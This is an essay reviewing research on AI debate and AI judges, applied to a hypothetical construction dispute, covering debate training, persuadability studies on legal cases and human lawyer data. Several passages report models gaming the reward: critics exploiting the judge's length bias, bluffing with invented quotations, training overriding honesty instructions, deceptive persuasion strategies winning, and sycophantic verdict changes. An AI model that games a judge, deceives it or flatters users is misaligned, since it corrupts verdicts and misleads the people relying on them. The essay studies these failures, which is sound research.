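The two sides did not balance on their own. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every case by writing longer and longer replies, which exploited the judge's preference for length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed, in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. This makes sense, because a solver that loses whatever it writes cannot learn from the verdicts which of its solutions are correct.

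Both sides were the same model and both were free to write at length, but a bias that either could exploit still favored the critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute this to the order of play. The critic reads the solution first and can adapt its attack to it, while the solver has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing it more the further it went over. All three limits led to similar peak accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy held up. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the designers restrict the players.

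A critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. The researchers also had to find the limit by trial and error, and they could see accuracy collapse because they knew the right answers. A tribunal without those answers would notice if respondents began to win almost every case, but it could easily mistake a smaller imbalance for a run of weak claims.

Telling the critic to be honest did not restrain it. By default, it was told to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic told to find the strongest evidence against the solution. Both would quibble over ambiguities in a problem's wording when they had no better objection.

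Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, but training on the verdicts gradually overrode this instruction, and the solver reached a similar peak accuracy. If a party trains its advocate only to win, that training might also override an instruction never to mislead the tribunal.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues fixed the solver and trained only the critic, using the known answers. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded it directly for doing so, but it improved slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too reluctant to change its verdict.

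### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could now rarely solve a problem itself and had to rely on what the two sides wrote. They compared three procedures: the solver alone, the solver and a critic, and the solver and a critic with a final rebuttal from the solver.

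The judge stayed most reliable with the rebuttal and least reliable with the solver alone, and the solver's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal made the solver nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and only a critic. In preliminary runs, adding a rebuttal did not help the normal judge, probably because the critic had already kept it reliable.

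Verdicts improved, but not because the advocates behaved better. With the weakened judge, the critic relied mainly on bluffs, such as invented quotations from the solution. When the solver could reply, it used capital letters, bold type and accusations against the critic. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without a rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues see this as tentative support for more rounds, but they don't know exactly why it works.

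Of the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to manipulation on both sides cancelling out. Both advocates manipulated more, and the judge did better than when only the critic had the last word. But the rebuttal also let the solver point out that a quotation was false, so the benefit may have come entirely from that correction rather than from the capital letters. This gives the builder and the client a reason to allow replies, particularly if the judge is a small, cheap model.

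### A better solver before a worse judge

According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems at about the same time, with a weaker model as judge. The result was less reassuring because, although the solver became more accurate, the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and this exploitation got worse as training continued.

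A solver can improve while the judge gets worse, because the solver only needs correct answers to win somewhat more often than wrong ones. If, hypothetically, spurious criticism lowers the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 30% for correct solutions and from 40% to 10% for wrong ones, the solver still wins more often with correct solutions.

For an AI developer this may be good enough. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they keep only the solver's first answer after training and discard the critic, so they mostly don't mind what the critic does as long as the answers improve. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. A court has the opposite priority because its job is to produce a verdict. With the invented figures above, a builder with a valid claim would lose 70% of the time.

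Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies mainly to how capable the models were before training. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B, which could already solve most of the problems in their easier set and judge most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments. The model in Kenton and colleagues' study still had a lot to learn about both solving and criticizing. Their explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different models and judges, so it is unclear which difference kept one judge reliable and not the other. Carro and colleagues, who cite both studies, still consider preventing exploitation of the judge an open problem.

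### Two submissions and no reply

In the builder's dispute, the judge reads two finished submissions and chooses between them. Kenton and colleagues tested a similar setup. They showed the judge two solutions that the solver had written independently and rewarded the one the judge preferred. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time. The test was preliminary, and two solutions by one model may well give the same answer, whereas the builder and the client always disagree. But the result suggests that the benefit in the main experiment came from criticism of a specific solution, since giving the judge a second solution to compare did not help.

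El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, also studied competition in which neither side could reply to the other. They trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and rewarded whichever of two messages a simulated audience preferred. The trained models won slightly more often than the untrained ones, and most of them made more false or harmful statements, despite instructions to stay truthful. False claims in one model's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in the other's. No opponent pointed out falsehoods to the audience, and the audience had no right answer to find, so a tribunal with the case file should be harder to mislead.

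The results of an older experiment are more favorable to competing submissions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used the task with stories hidden from the judge. Two copies of a small Llama 3 model argued for assigned answers, as the builder's and the client's advocates do. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches and was trained to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in its side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts and then left unchanged.

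Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. When equally trained copies debated each other, the judge was four percentage points more accurate than before this training. Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants. The judge then accepted the consultants' answers 50% of the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training, while the consultants seem to have quoted less and repeated themselves more. Replies had little to do with the debaters' success, since debates with one speech per side led to verdicts as accurate as those with two. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% when it read two consultants' cases side by side, although neither consultant had seen the other's arguments.

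These results probably differ from Kenton and colleagues' because the judges could see different material. Arnesen and colleagues' judge lacked the story, so a second set of quotations gave it new facts. Kenton and colleagues' judge had the whole problem and needed help finding the mistake. A judge with the full contract and correspondence is in a similar position to Kenton and colleagues' judge, so it is more likely to benefit from replies than from more quotations.

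*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) also used hidden stories, but evolved the models' instructions instead of changing their parameters. The experiment began with 35 short strategies in seven families, including logic, authority, flattery and deception. In each of 20 generations, the strategies competed in debates, the weaker half of almost every family was removed, and a model wrote variations on the survivors.

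Higher-rated strategies generally led to more accurate verdicts when both sides used them. In one set of runs the correlation was 0.89, though this included a family of strategies that Reedi and colleagues had deliberately kept bad, which probably inflates the correlation. In another run, the logical strategies led for most of the contest, but the deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. A short experiment could therefore mislead researchers about which arguments eventually win.

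Reedi and colleagues compared evolving strategies for persuasion with evolving pairs of strategies that helped the judge find the right answer. In their main result, the gap between training and test accuracy was up to 13.94 points smaller for strategies evolved for persuasion, but that figure comes from the smallest model and only three questions. With 100 questions, persuasion was ahead by 0.6 points for the smallest model and 3.2 for the largest, and behind by 1.6 for the one in between. They advise against optimizing for persuasion alone because it can reward deception. They also limited each argument to 150 words, partly to keep the judge's preference for longer arguments from deciding the debates.

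### From one model in two roles to two parties

In most of these experiments, a single model again played both sides. In a real dispute, one party may train its advocate while the other buys a standard model and uses it without training it further. Kenton and colleagues tried something like this in preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn. The results were no better than with no critic, and sometimes worse, so they conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

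Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found less need for this in a 2026 experiment that simulated optimization. It generated many solutions and criticisms for 28 problems in programming, formal proof and abstract puzzles, then selected those that did best before the judge. When only the solutions to the programming problems were selected this way, the judge accepted more of them, but fewer were correct. Adding an unoptimized critic removed this effect, and optimizing the critic as well brought no measurable improvement. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs.

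These results are compatible if a standard critic is good enough until the solver learns to beat it. Picking the best of ten attempts applies far less optimization pressure than full training, and Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that optimizing the critic may matter only when that pressure is higher. A client with a standard model might therefore be safe against a builder who redrafts a few times, but not against one whose firm has trained a model on thousands of verdicts. The sample of 28 problems is too small to settle the question.

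Such a firm could probably reuse what it learned. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are similar from one question to the next, while each mathematical problem needs its own method. Likewise, an advocate trained on skylight disputes may learn a good deal about the judge that it can use in drainage disputes, even if it learns little about drainage. A party that appears before the tribunal only once has no such opportunity unless it can buy an advocate that someone else has trained.

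A tribunal could use a different judge from the one the parties practised on. Arnesen and colleagues tested their trained models on GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. The debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. It seems the consultants learned what worked on one particular judge, while the debaters learned arguments that worked more generally. Changing the judge should therefore weaken tricks more than it penalizes good advocacy, although it would not remove biases that the two judges share.

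The tribunal can also impose rules, as the experimenters did. Equal word limits are easy to set, but they would not by themselves remove the advantage of replying last. Another option is to limit what the judge has to weigh. *RLAC* (2025) describes a training method in which a critic names one claim that is likely to be wrong and an outside verifier checks it. In a dispute, the client's advocate might identify one date in the builder's submission, and a clerk or program could compare it with the site log, so the tone of the objection would make no difference.

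The right to concede is harder to reproduce, since the client's advocate has to oppose even a valid claim. Encouragingly, Kenton and colleagues' judge remained reliable even though the critic rarely conceded by the end of training. But the solver chose its own answer and was still trying to be right, whereas a builder with a bad claim needs an advocate who will defend it anyway.

In mathematics, the judge also has something definite to check. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when a question has no objectively correct answer. Elasky and colleagues likewise caution that their results with code and logic puzzles may not carry over to less clear-cut subjects.

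## Experiments on contested legal cases

In Suttle and Lillis's experiments, two AI advocates argue opposite sides of a legal case before an AI judge, which makes their work the closest to the builder's dispute. They built the experiments from cases where competent judges read the same file and disagree about who should win, as happens in many lawsuits. These cases differ from mathematics problems, where a wrong solution stays wrong however well someone defends it.

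### Fifteen cases that divided the court

Suttle and Lillis chose appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, which they took as a sign that experts could reasonably disagree. They drew five at random from a collection of US Courts of Appeals decisions and took the five most recent from each of two other courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and the Irish Supreme Court. OpenAI's o1 model summarized each case in three paragraphs of facts and two of legal argument.

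Suttle and Lillis chose GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the advocates because early tests suggested that they differed in skill. Each advocate wrote ten arguments for each side of every case, five after reading only the facts and the central legal question, and five after also reading the real lawyers' arguments. This produced 300 arguments per advocate and 1,200 in total.

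For each trial, Suttle and Lillis picked a case at random, drew one argument for each side, each from a different advocate, and randomized the order of the arguments. They then gave the text to 20 AI judges. The 20 judges were about a dozen models, most of them used at two levels of private reasoning, and each judge decided about 1,200 trials.

These advocates were much more restrained than the builder's. Each wrote a single argument of up to 300 words, under instructions to be honest and faithful to the facts, and never tested a draft on a stand-in judge. The results therefore show the effect of differences in ordinary skill. Advocates that deliberately exploited a judge's biases might have had a larger effect.

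### From persuadability to win rates

For a pair of advocates, persuadability is

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one wins 75 cases out of 100 and the other 25, the result is 50/200, or 0.25. Adding this to 50% gives the stronger advocate's win rate, here 75%. A judge's overall score is the average across all six pairs of advocates.

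All 20 judges were persuadable to a statistically significant degree. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. (These are Suttle and Lillis's rounded figures; their highest score, 0.2008, is closer to 70%.) When the strongest advocate, usually GPT-5.1, faced the weakest, usually GPT-4o, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Because each advocate argued both sides about equally often, these win rates reflect tilt.

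The lowest averages slightly overstate persuasion because the formula counts any lead as persuasion, whichever advocate has it, and some lead will arise by chance. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that decided by coin toss would still score around 0.04, equivalent to a win rate of 54%. The figures for single pairs are also imprecise. Each judge decided about 116 trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 in each half of the experiment, so a win rate of 73% could be off by eight points either way.

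### Two reasons for a low score

Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests to find out whether a low-scoring judge was sticking to its own view or failing to compare the arguments. The table shows the results for seven of the judges. The first two columns of figures come from trials in which the advocates had read only the facts.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Strongest advocate against weakest | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Verdicts changed by one unopposed argument |
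|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 72% | 38% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 70% | 82% | 26% | 93% |

Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before the extra tests, so the last two figures in its row come from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

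In the order test, Suttle and Lillis repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments swapped. A judge that decided by coin toss would change half of its verdicts on average. As judges, GPT-5-nano changed 58% of its verdicts and Gemini changed 11%, although the two had looked equally hard to persuade.

Part of this change would have happened anyway, because the judges are inconsistent. Suttle and Lillis compare the figures with how often each judge departed from its usual verdict when it decided the same cases without arguments, which was 8% for Gemini and 28% for GPT-5-nano. But two runs can disagree with each other more often than either departs from the usual verdict. A judge that gives its usual verdict 92% of the time may disagree with itself in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of repeated runs. Only 11% of Gemini's verdicts changed, so order may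 have made no difference to it. The same calculation gives at most 40% for GPT-5-nano and at most 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, well below the 18% of Claude's verdicts that changed.

At least seven judges also leaned toward one position in the order, and most of these favored the party that came second. Mistral Small chose the first party only 35% of the time.

In the one-sided test, each judge first decided the case without any arguments, then decided it afresh after reading one argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. GPT-5-nano changed 82% of its verdicts and Gemini changed 7%. GPT-5-nano is very easy to persuade, and it seems to score low with two advocates because it can't compare their arguments. Gemini more likely scores low because it holds to its own analysis.

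Claude Sonnet 4.5 significantly favored one party in 13 of the 15 cases, regardless of which advocates argued, while GPT-5-nano did so in only eight. The party Claude favored had won in the real court in only six of those 13 cases.

Suttle and Lillis also presented the one-sided argument as a reply in a conversation, after the judge had announced its decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 55% of the time instead of 11%. They attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained to be helpful to agree with the user. With two advocates there is no single user to agree with, but the problem would return if a tribunal let only the losing party comment on a draft award.

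### Whether an opponent offsets the persuasion

The table's 82% and 63% figures cover different sets of cases, so the gap between them doesn't show that opposing arguments largely cancel out. GPT-5-nano gave way to an unopposed argument 82% of the time, counting only cases in which the advocate argued against the judge's first verdict. The strongest advocate's 63% win rate against an opponent covers all cases, including the roughly half in which the judge would have favored that advocate's side without any argument.

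The stronger advocate's overall win rate, *w*, can be used to roughly estimate how often it won when the judge initially favored the other side. That rate must be at least 2*w* − 1, even if the advocate won every case in which the judge already favored its side. The rate is at most *w* if the advocate did no better against the judge's initial view than with it.

| Judge | Strong advocate overcame the judge's first view, unopposed | Same, with a weaker opponent |
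|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 82% | 26% to 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93% | 64% to 82% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 76% | 79% to 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 45% to 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 47% to 73% |

Even a weaker opponent offset some of the persuasion for the first two judges, but it made little difference for DeepSeek-chat. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the opponent seems to have hurt its own side. The strong advocate changed these judges' initial views far more often when a weaker advocate defended those views than when nobody did.

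A capable judge that hears only one side may work out the other side's case for itself, but when an advocate presents that case badly, the judge may assume there is no better argument. Suttle and Lillis do not make this comparison, which combines separate runs. The lower ends of the ranges could be off by about 15 points, but the gap for the last two judges would still be large. If the pattern is real, a client with a poor advocate might do better before such a judge by submitting the documents without an argument.

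These results do not show whether manipulation by equal advocates cancels out. That would require comparing the verdict in each case with and without the advocates' arguments. Suttle and Lillis mainly report win rates, because they consider a verdict without arguments an unsuitable baseline in law, where the parties' arguments are supposed to matter.

### What moved the judges

The stronger advocates might have won by finding better legal points. If so, showing every advocate the real lawyers' arguments should have narrowed the gap between them. Persuadability did fall for 14 of the 20 judges, but the drops were small and none was significant.

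A more sensitive test matched an advocate against a copy of itself, with only one of the two having seen the real arguments. The copy that had seen them won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Its win rate averaged 61% for GPT-4o and 54% for GPT-5.1, which fits the idea that the weaker advocate had missed more of the arguments on its own. With DeepSeek-chat as judge, GPT-4o won 68% of the time against itself when it had the real arguments, while GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o 90% of the time. Missing points therefore seem to explain only part of the gap between the two models, although GPT-4o may also have made poor use of the points it received.

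Judges were usually more persuadable in the American cases than in the Irish ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sided with the stronger advocate 70% of the time in the American cases and 57% of the time in the Irish ones. Models probably know more American law than Irish law, so Suttle and Lillis take this as a hint that legal substance matters, not only style. But there were only five cases per country, so the difference could just as well come from the particular cases used.

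Making more arguments helped before some judges and hurt before others. The advocate that made more separate points won 59% of the time before Qwen3-8B with reasoning, but only 43% before Gemini 3 Pro with little reasoning. The builder's advocate would therefore do better to keep its two weak points before Qwen and cut them before Gemini. The point counts are rough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the points for the full set, and two research assistants agreed on the number in only one of 50 submissions.

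Submissions that relied mainly on the wording of the law did better than those that relied on its purpose. GPT-5.1 relied mainly on purpose in 36% of its submissions, compared with 55% to 66% for the other three advocates, which may be one reason it won more. But Suttle and Lillis point out that an advocate may turn to purpose when the wording is against them, in which case the weak position explains both the choice of argument and the defeat.

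Human readers did not clearly share the AI judges' preferences. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, but neither put GPT-4o last, whereas the AI judges consistently did. The AI judges may be responding to something a lawyer would ignore, or the graduates may have missed a real difference in quality. Legal experts also disagreed on a related task in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025). They rated how satisfied the parties to a simulated mediation would be, and their agreement score was 0.344, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

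### Whether the better argument ought to win

When a case has no agreed right answer, nobody can show that the stronger advocate should have lost. One could even argue that the judges did their job, especially if GPT-5.1 won by pointing out a clause that GPT-4o had overlooked.

The objection concerns equal treatment. If two builders have the same contract, the same emails and the same six-week delay, but only one can afford the better model, their chances with DeepSeek-chat as judge could be very different, even though no fact or rule separates their cases. Each verdict may be defensible on its own, but the difference between them is hard to justify. The missed clause doesn't justify it either, since the judge has the file and could have found the clause for whichever builder overlooked it.

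Suttle and Lillis leave open how persuadable an AI judge should be. They call this ultimately a political question, which depends on what people expect of a justice system and how it should treat those who argue less well. But they object to judges whose low persuadability scores reflect confusion, and to verdicts that depend on the order of the arguments. As Scottish Legal News' *Study* (2026) reports, they want persuadability to become a standard measure for AI systems in legal use, and they worry about access to justice if better tools win cases.

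How serious the problem is also depends on how human judges would respond to the same arguments, which Suttle and Lillis leave to future work. Research on the skill of human lawyers gives some indication, but it comes from quite different cases.

### Clear rules and sympathetic parties

Skill may matter less when the law clearly favors one side. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A woman was severely injured as a passenger in a friend's car, and a court valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law capped such awards at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied.

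Half of the versions used a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. The other half used a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which the designers took to be the state where both parties lived. The versions also differed in where the accident happened and which party seemed more deserving. In every version, the judge received a legal memorandum from each side.

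GPT-5 reached the intended legal answer in all 200 runs, while the human judges did so 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the human judges favored the more sympathetic party. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and GPT-4.1 50%.

An advocate whose side was wrong on the law therefore had no success with the two best models, even though it had a memorandum. This fits the log-odds model, in which effort has little influence when the merits are strong. But the quality of the two memoranda stayed much the same throughout, so the experiment can't show what a far better advocate on the wrong side would have achieved.

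Posner and Saran also doubt that every departure from the intended answer was an error. The looser standard lets a judge weigh several connections, and one human judge made a reasoned case for Kansas based on the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment there. The human judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the designers' reading of the law called for it in 46%. They may have been reluctant to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages. In the builder's dispute, a clause that extends the deadline after a design change is close to a rule, while deciding whether a six-week delay was reasonable means applying a standard.

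Human judges responded to sympathy in an earlier experiment, in which 31 federal judges decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The defendant was either remorseful or defiant, and the precedent either supported conviction or opposed it. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-4o on the same appeal. When the defendant was remorseful and the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the human judges upheld it about 40% of the time. GPT-4o behaved more like a group of law students who had decided the same case than like the judges.

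GPT-4o still didn't take sympathy into account when told that real judges do. Sympathy affected its answers only when the researchers asked it to assess the lower court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the case as a judge. Sympathy did affect some other models, including Llama 4 Scout, so an advocate can't assume that every AI judge will ignore it. Posner and Saran are unsure whether following the law as strictly as GPT-4o did makes a judge better or worse. Human judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid an unjust result, and few people think law students make better judges than professionals.

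Sympathy in these two experiments came from facts about the parties. An explicit plea is closer to what an advocate would write. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested pleas on 20 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 helped create 500 disputed criminal cases and wrote statements in which the defendants justified themselves, expressed remorse or appealed for sympathy. Each model then decided the cases with and without the defendant's statement, playing jurors of differing backgrounds and political views.

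Between 68% and 86% of decisions stayed the same, depending on the model. For 15 of the 20 models, the statement made verdicts harsher on average. Claude Opus 4.6 became more lenient in 8% of decisions and harsher in 14%. Wu notes that human jurors can also take an emotional appeal as a sign of guilt.

GPT-5.5 changed almost 18% of its decisions, becoming more lenient in 8.8% and harsher in 9.0%. This near-even split resembles noise more than persuasion. Some of the changes may reflect the inconsistency that a judge shows on identical text, which Wu's comparison does not separate from the effect of the statements. No prosecutor replied to the statements, so the experiment does not show whether an opponent could have changed their effect.

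### Strengthening one side of a simulated trial

In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used files from real Chinese civil cases and had language models play the plaintiff, the defendant and the judge through a full hearing, with evidence, debate and closing statements. Another model scored each judgment by how closely it matched the real court's. A direct test of cancellation needs four versions of this experiment, and they ran three, leaving out the one in which both sides are stronger.

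| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary parties | 5.47 |
| Stronger plaintiff | 5.82 |
| Stronger defendant | 4.91 |
| Evidence in a different order | 5.09 |

Strengthening the plaintiff brought the judgments closer to the real ones, and strengthening the defendant moved them further away. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that a clear plaintiff helps the judge identify the claims and remedies, and that the plaintiff's demand may also anchor the award. Another possible explanation is that the real courts mostly found for plaintiffs, in which case anything that helped plaintiffs win would increase agreement with the real judgments, whether or not the judge understood the case better.

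The scores measure similarity to another judgment, so they don't show how often either party won. The comparison also used only 30 cases. The order of the evidence mattered about as much as the parties' strength, which is consistent with what Suttle and Lillis found for the order of arguments.

The hearing helped a little. In the main comparison, on 100 cases, judgments scored 5.19 after a hearing and 5.11 when the same model decided from the facts alone. With two other judges, the gain was about a third of a point. Changing the judge made a larger difference than adding a hearing. With the parties' models held fixed, scores ranged from 4.54 with the small Qwen3-4B as judge to 5.39 with two much larger models.

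A hearing also gives advocates more ways to misbehave, and the judge has to stop them. In *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025), a simulated prosecutor asked leading questions, and the simulated judge enforced the rules on questioning poorly. The builder's tribunal avoids this problem by accepting only written submissions, but would face it if it added live exchanges to get the benefits of debate.

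### Which model decides

The judges in all of these experiments differed from one another, so the parties can also compete over which judge decides their case. Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean tested for such differences in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. They used 99 real complaints by customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, about matters such as unauthorized withdrawals and disputed charges. Panels of human jurors had already decided these complaints through Kleros, an online dispute service. Two models then decided them under the same instructions.

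ChatGPT 5.5 found for the customer in three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, closer to the human result. When a newer version, Claude Opus 4.8, decided the same 99 cases, 11 verdicts changed, ten of them in favor of the exchange. Such an uneven split would be unlikely if the changes were random. The exchange's win rate rose from 86% to 95%.

The newer version was stricter about proof. One customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been inactive since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorized it. The older version found a strong case of fraud, while the newer one also found Lemon's defense weak but held that the customer still had to prove the claim.

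All three authors hold positions at Kleros, which has a commercial interest in panels of jurors as an alternative to a single AI judge. They do not report how often each model changed its verdict on a repeated run. If the differences between models are real, a company could gain more by naming a favorable model in its standard contract than by hiring a better advocate. The customer could not remove that advantage by hiring an equally good advocate, because it comes from the judge. The authors recommend disclosing the model and version, letting parties challenge the choice, and using panels of several models.

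An update can also change how easily a good argument sways a judge. Suttle and Lillis tested models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones are now in use. The large closed models they tested were mostly less persuadable than the small ones from the same developers, so a current judge may be harder to sway. But current advocates are stronger too, and the persuadability score depends on the gap between the two advocates as well as on the judge. A tribunal would need to repeat the test with its own judge and the advocates that parties use, and again after each update.

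## What human lawyers show about one-sided and two-sided representation

Some parties to human disputes hire a lawyer and others don't, so records of these disputes cover all four combinations needed to test cancellation directly.

### Wage arbitration in New Jersey

Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, studied 814 pay disputes between New Jersey municipalities and their police and fire unions from 1978 to 1995. Each side proposed a percentage raise, and the arbitrator had to choose one of the two proposals. The table shows how often the employer won.

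| | Union has no lawyer | Union has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Employer has no lawyer | 41% (61 cases) | 19% (253 cases) |
| Employer has a lawyer | 71% (79 cases) | 45% (421 cases) |

A lawyer on one side made a large difference, but when both sides had lawyers, the employer won about as often as when neither did. Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that a lawyer moved the arbitrator's preferred raise by a little over two percentage points, and that each point was worth $2,000 to $3,000 per officer in the long run. Fees were about $5,000 for a union and up to $15,000 for an employer, so hiring a lawyer paid off for a unit of as few as five to ten officers. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the economic models, since both sides end up paying for roughly the result they would have had without lawyers. Both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978, and by 1995 each side used one in about 90%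 of cases.

The similarity between 41% and 45% is weaker evidence of cancellation than it looks. Only 61 disputes had no lawyers, so the four-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The figures are also averages over different disputes. If employers win 41 of 100 disputes without lawyers and would win 45 of the same 100 with lawyers on both sides, the lawyers could have changed as few as four verdicts or as many as 86. Ashenfelter and colleagues think results probably vary less when both sides have lawyers, but they don't measure this.

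The parties also chose whether to hire a lawyer, and those with strong cases may have been more likely to hire one. Ashenfelter and colleagues partly address this by adjusting for the year and the two sides' offers, since an employer who offers a generous raise is more likely to win with or without a lawyer. In the 620 disputes with recorded offers, a lawyer still raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. They also argue that lawyers have less reason to turn away weak cases in a wage dispute, because a lawyer can persuade the client to make a more reasonable offer. In a dispute over past events, such as the builder's, the facts are already fixed. They acknowledge that only a randomized experiment could remove the problem.

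Lawyers moderated some offers. From 1978 to 1983, the gap between the two sides' proposals was about 0.6 percentage points smaller when the employer had a lawyer, but this effect later disappeared.

Ashenfelter and colleagues found similar patterns in other researchers' data on three more kinds of dispute. In the table, the first party is the union, the plaintiff or the mother.

| Dispute | Outcome | No lawyers | First party only | Second party only | Both |
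|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissals of unionized workers | Union wins | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Civil claims in Pittsburgh | Share of claim awarded | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| Child custody in California | Mother gets physical custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

The Pittsburgh claims, which included breaches of contract, are the closest to the builder's dispute. A plaintiff who paid a lawyer the customary third of the award would keep 43% of the claim when both sides had lawyers, compared with 60% when neither did. But a plaintiff without a lawyer could expect only 24% against a defendant who had one. The custody figures are the hardest to interpret, because the fathers who hire lawyers may be the ones who want custody.

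### Lawyers assigned at random

These tables treat all lawyers alike. When both parties have an advocate, the important factor is how much one advocate differs from another. The way some public defender systems assign cases lets researchers measure this difference.

Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, studied 76 public defenders in Las Vegas, whose office assigned them 11,866 felony cases at random. Overall, 39% of defendants went to jail or prison. The rate was 14 percentage points lower with a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability than with one at the 10th.

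Luck may account for part of this gap. With an average of 156 cases each, equally skilled lawyers would still show a gap of about ten points. Unless the 14 points already exclude this, the gap due to skill is nearer ten, because variation from luck and variation from skill add as squares. The lawyers did differ in skill, since equally skilled lawyers would show a spread this large by chance less than once in a thousand times. The article gives two incompatible gaps for sentence length, 1.2 months and 5.8 months, so the incarceration figure is safer to use. A follow-up, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (Abrams and Yoon, 2008), reports that knowing which lawyer handled a case doubles how much of the variation in sentences can be explained.

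Far fewer than 5% of the Las Vegas cases went to trial, so most of the difference between lawyers must have come from bargaining with prosecutors. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well the lawyers persuaded judges.

Anderson and Heaton, in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, examined 3,157 murder defendants in Philadelphia who could not afford a lawyer. The courts assigned every fifth defendant to the public defender's office and the rest to private lawyers appointed by a judge. Many defendants later changed lawyers. At the formal arraignment, public defenders represented 59% of those assigned to them and 16% of the others, so the assignment raised a defendant's chance of having one by only 44 points. Life sentences were 6.7 points less common among defendants assigned a public defender (19.5% compared with 26.2%). Dividing 6.7 by 0.44 gives a reduction of about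 15 points from actually having a public defender.

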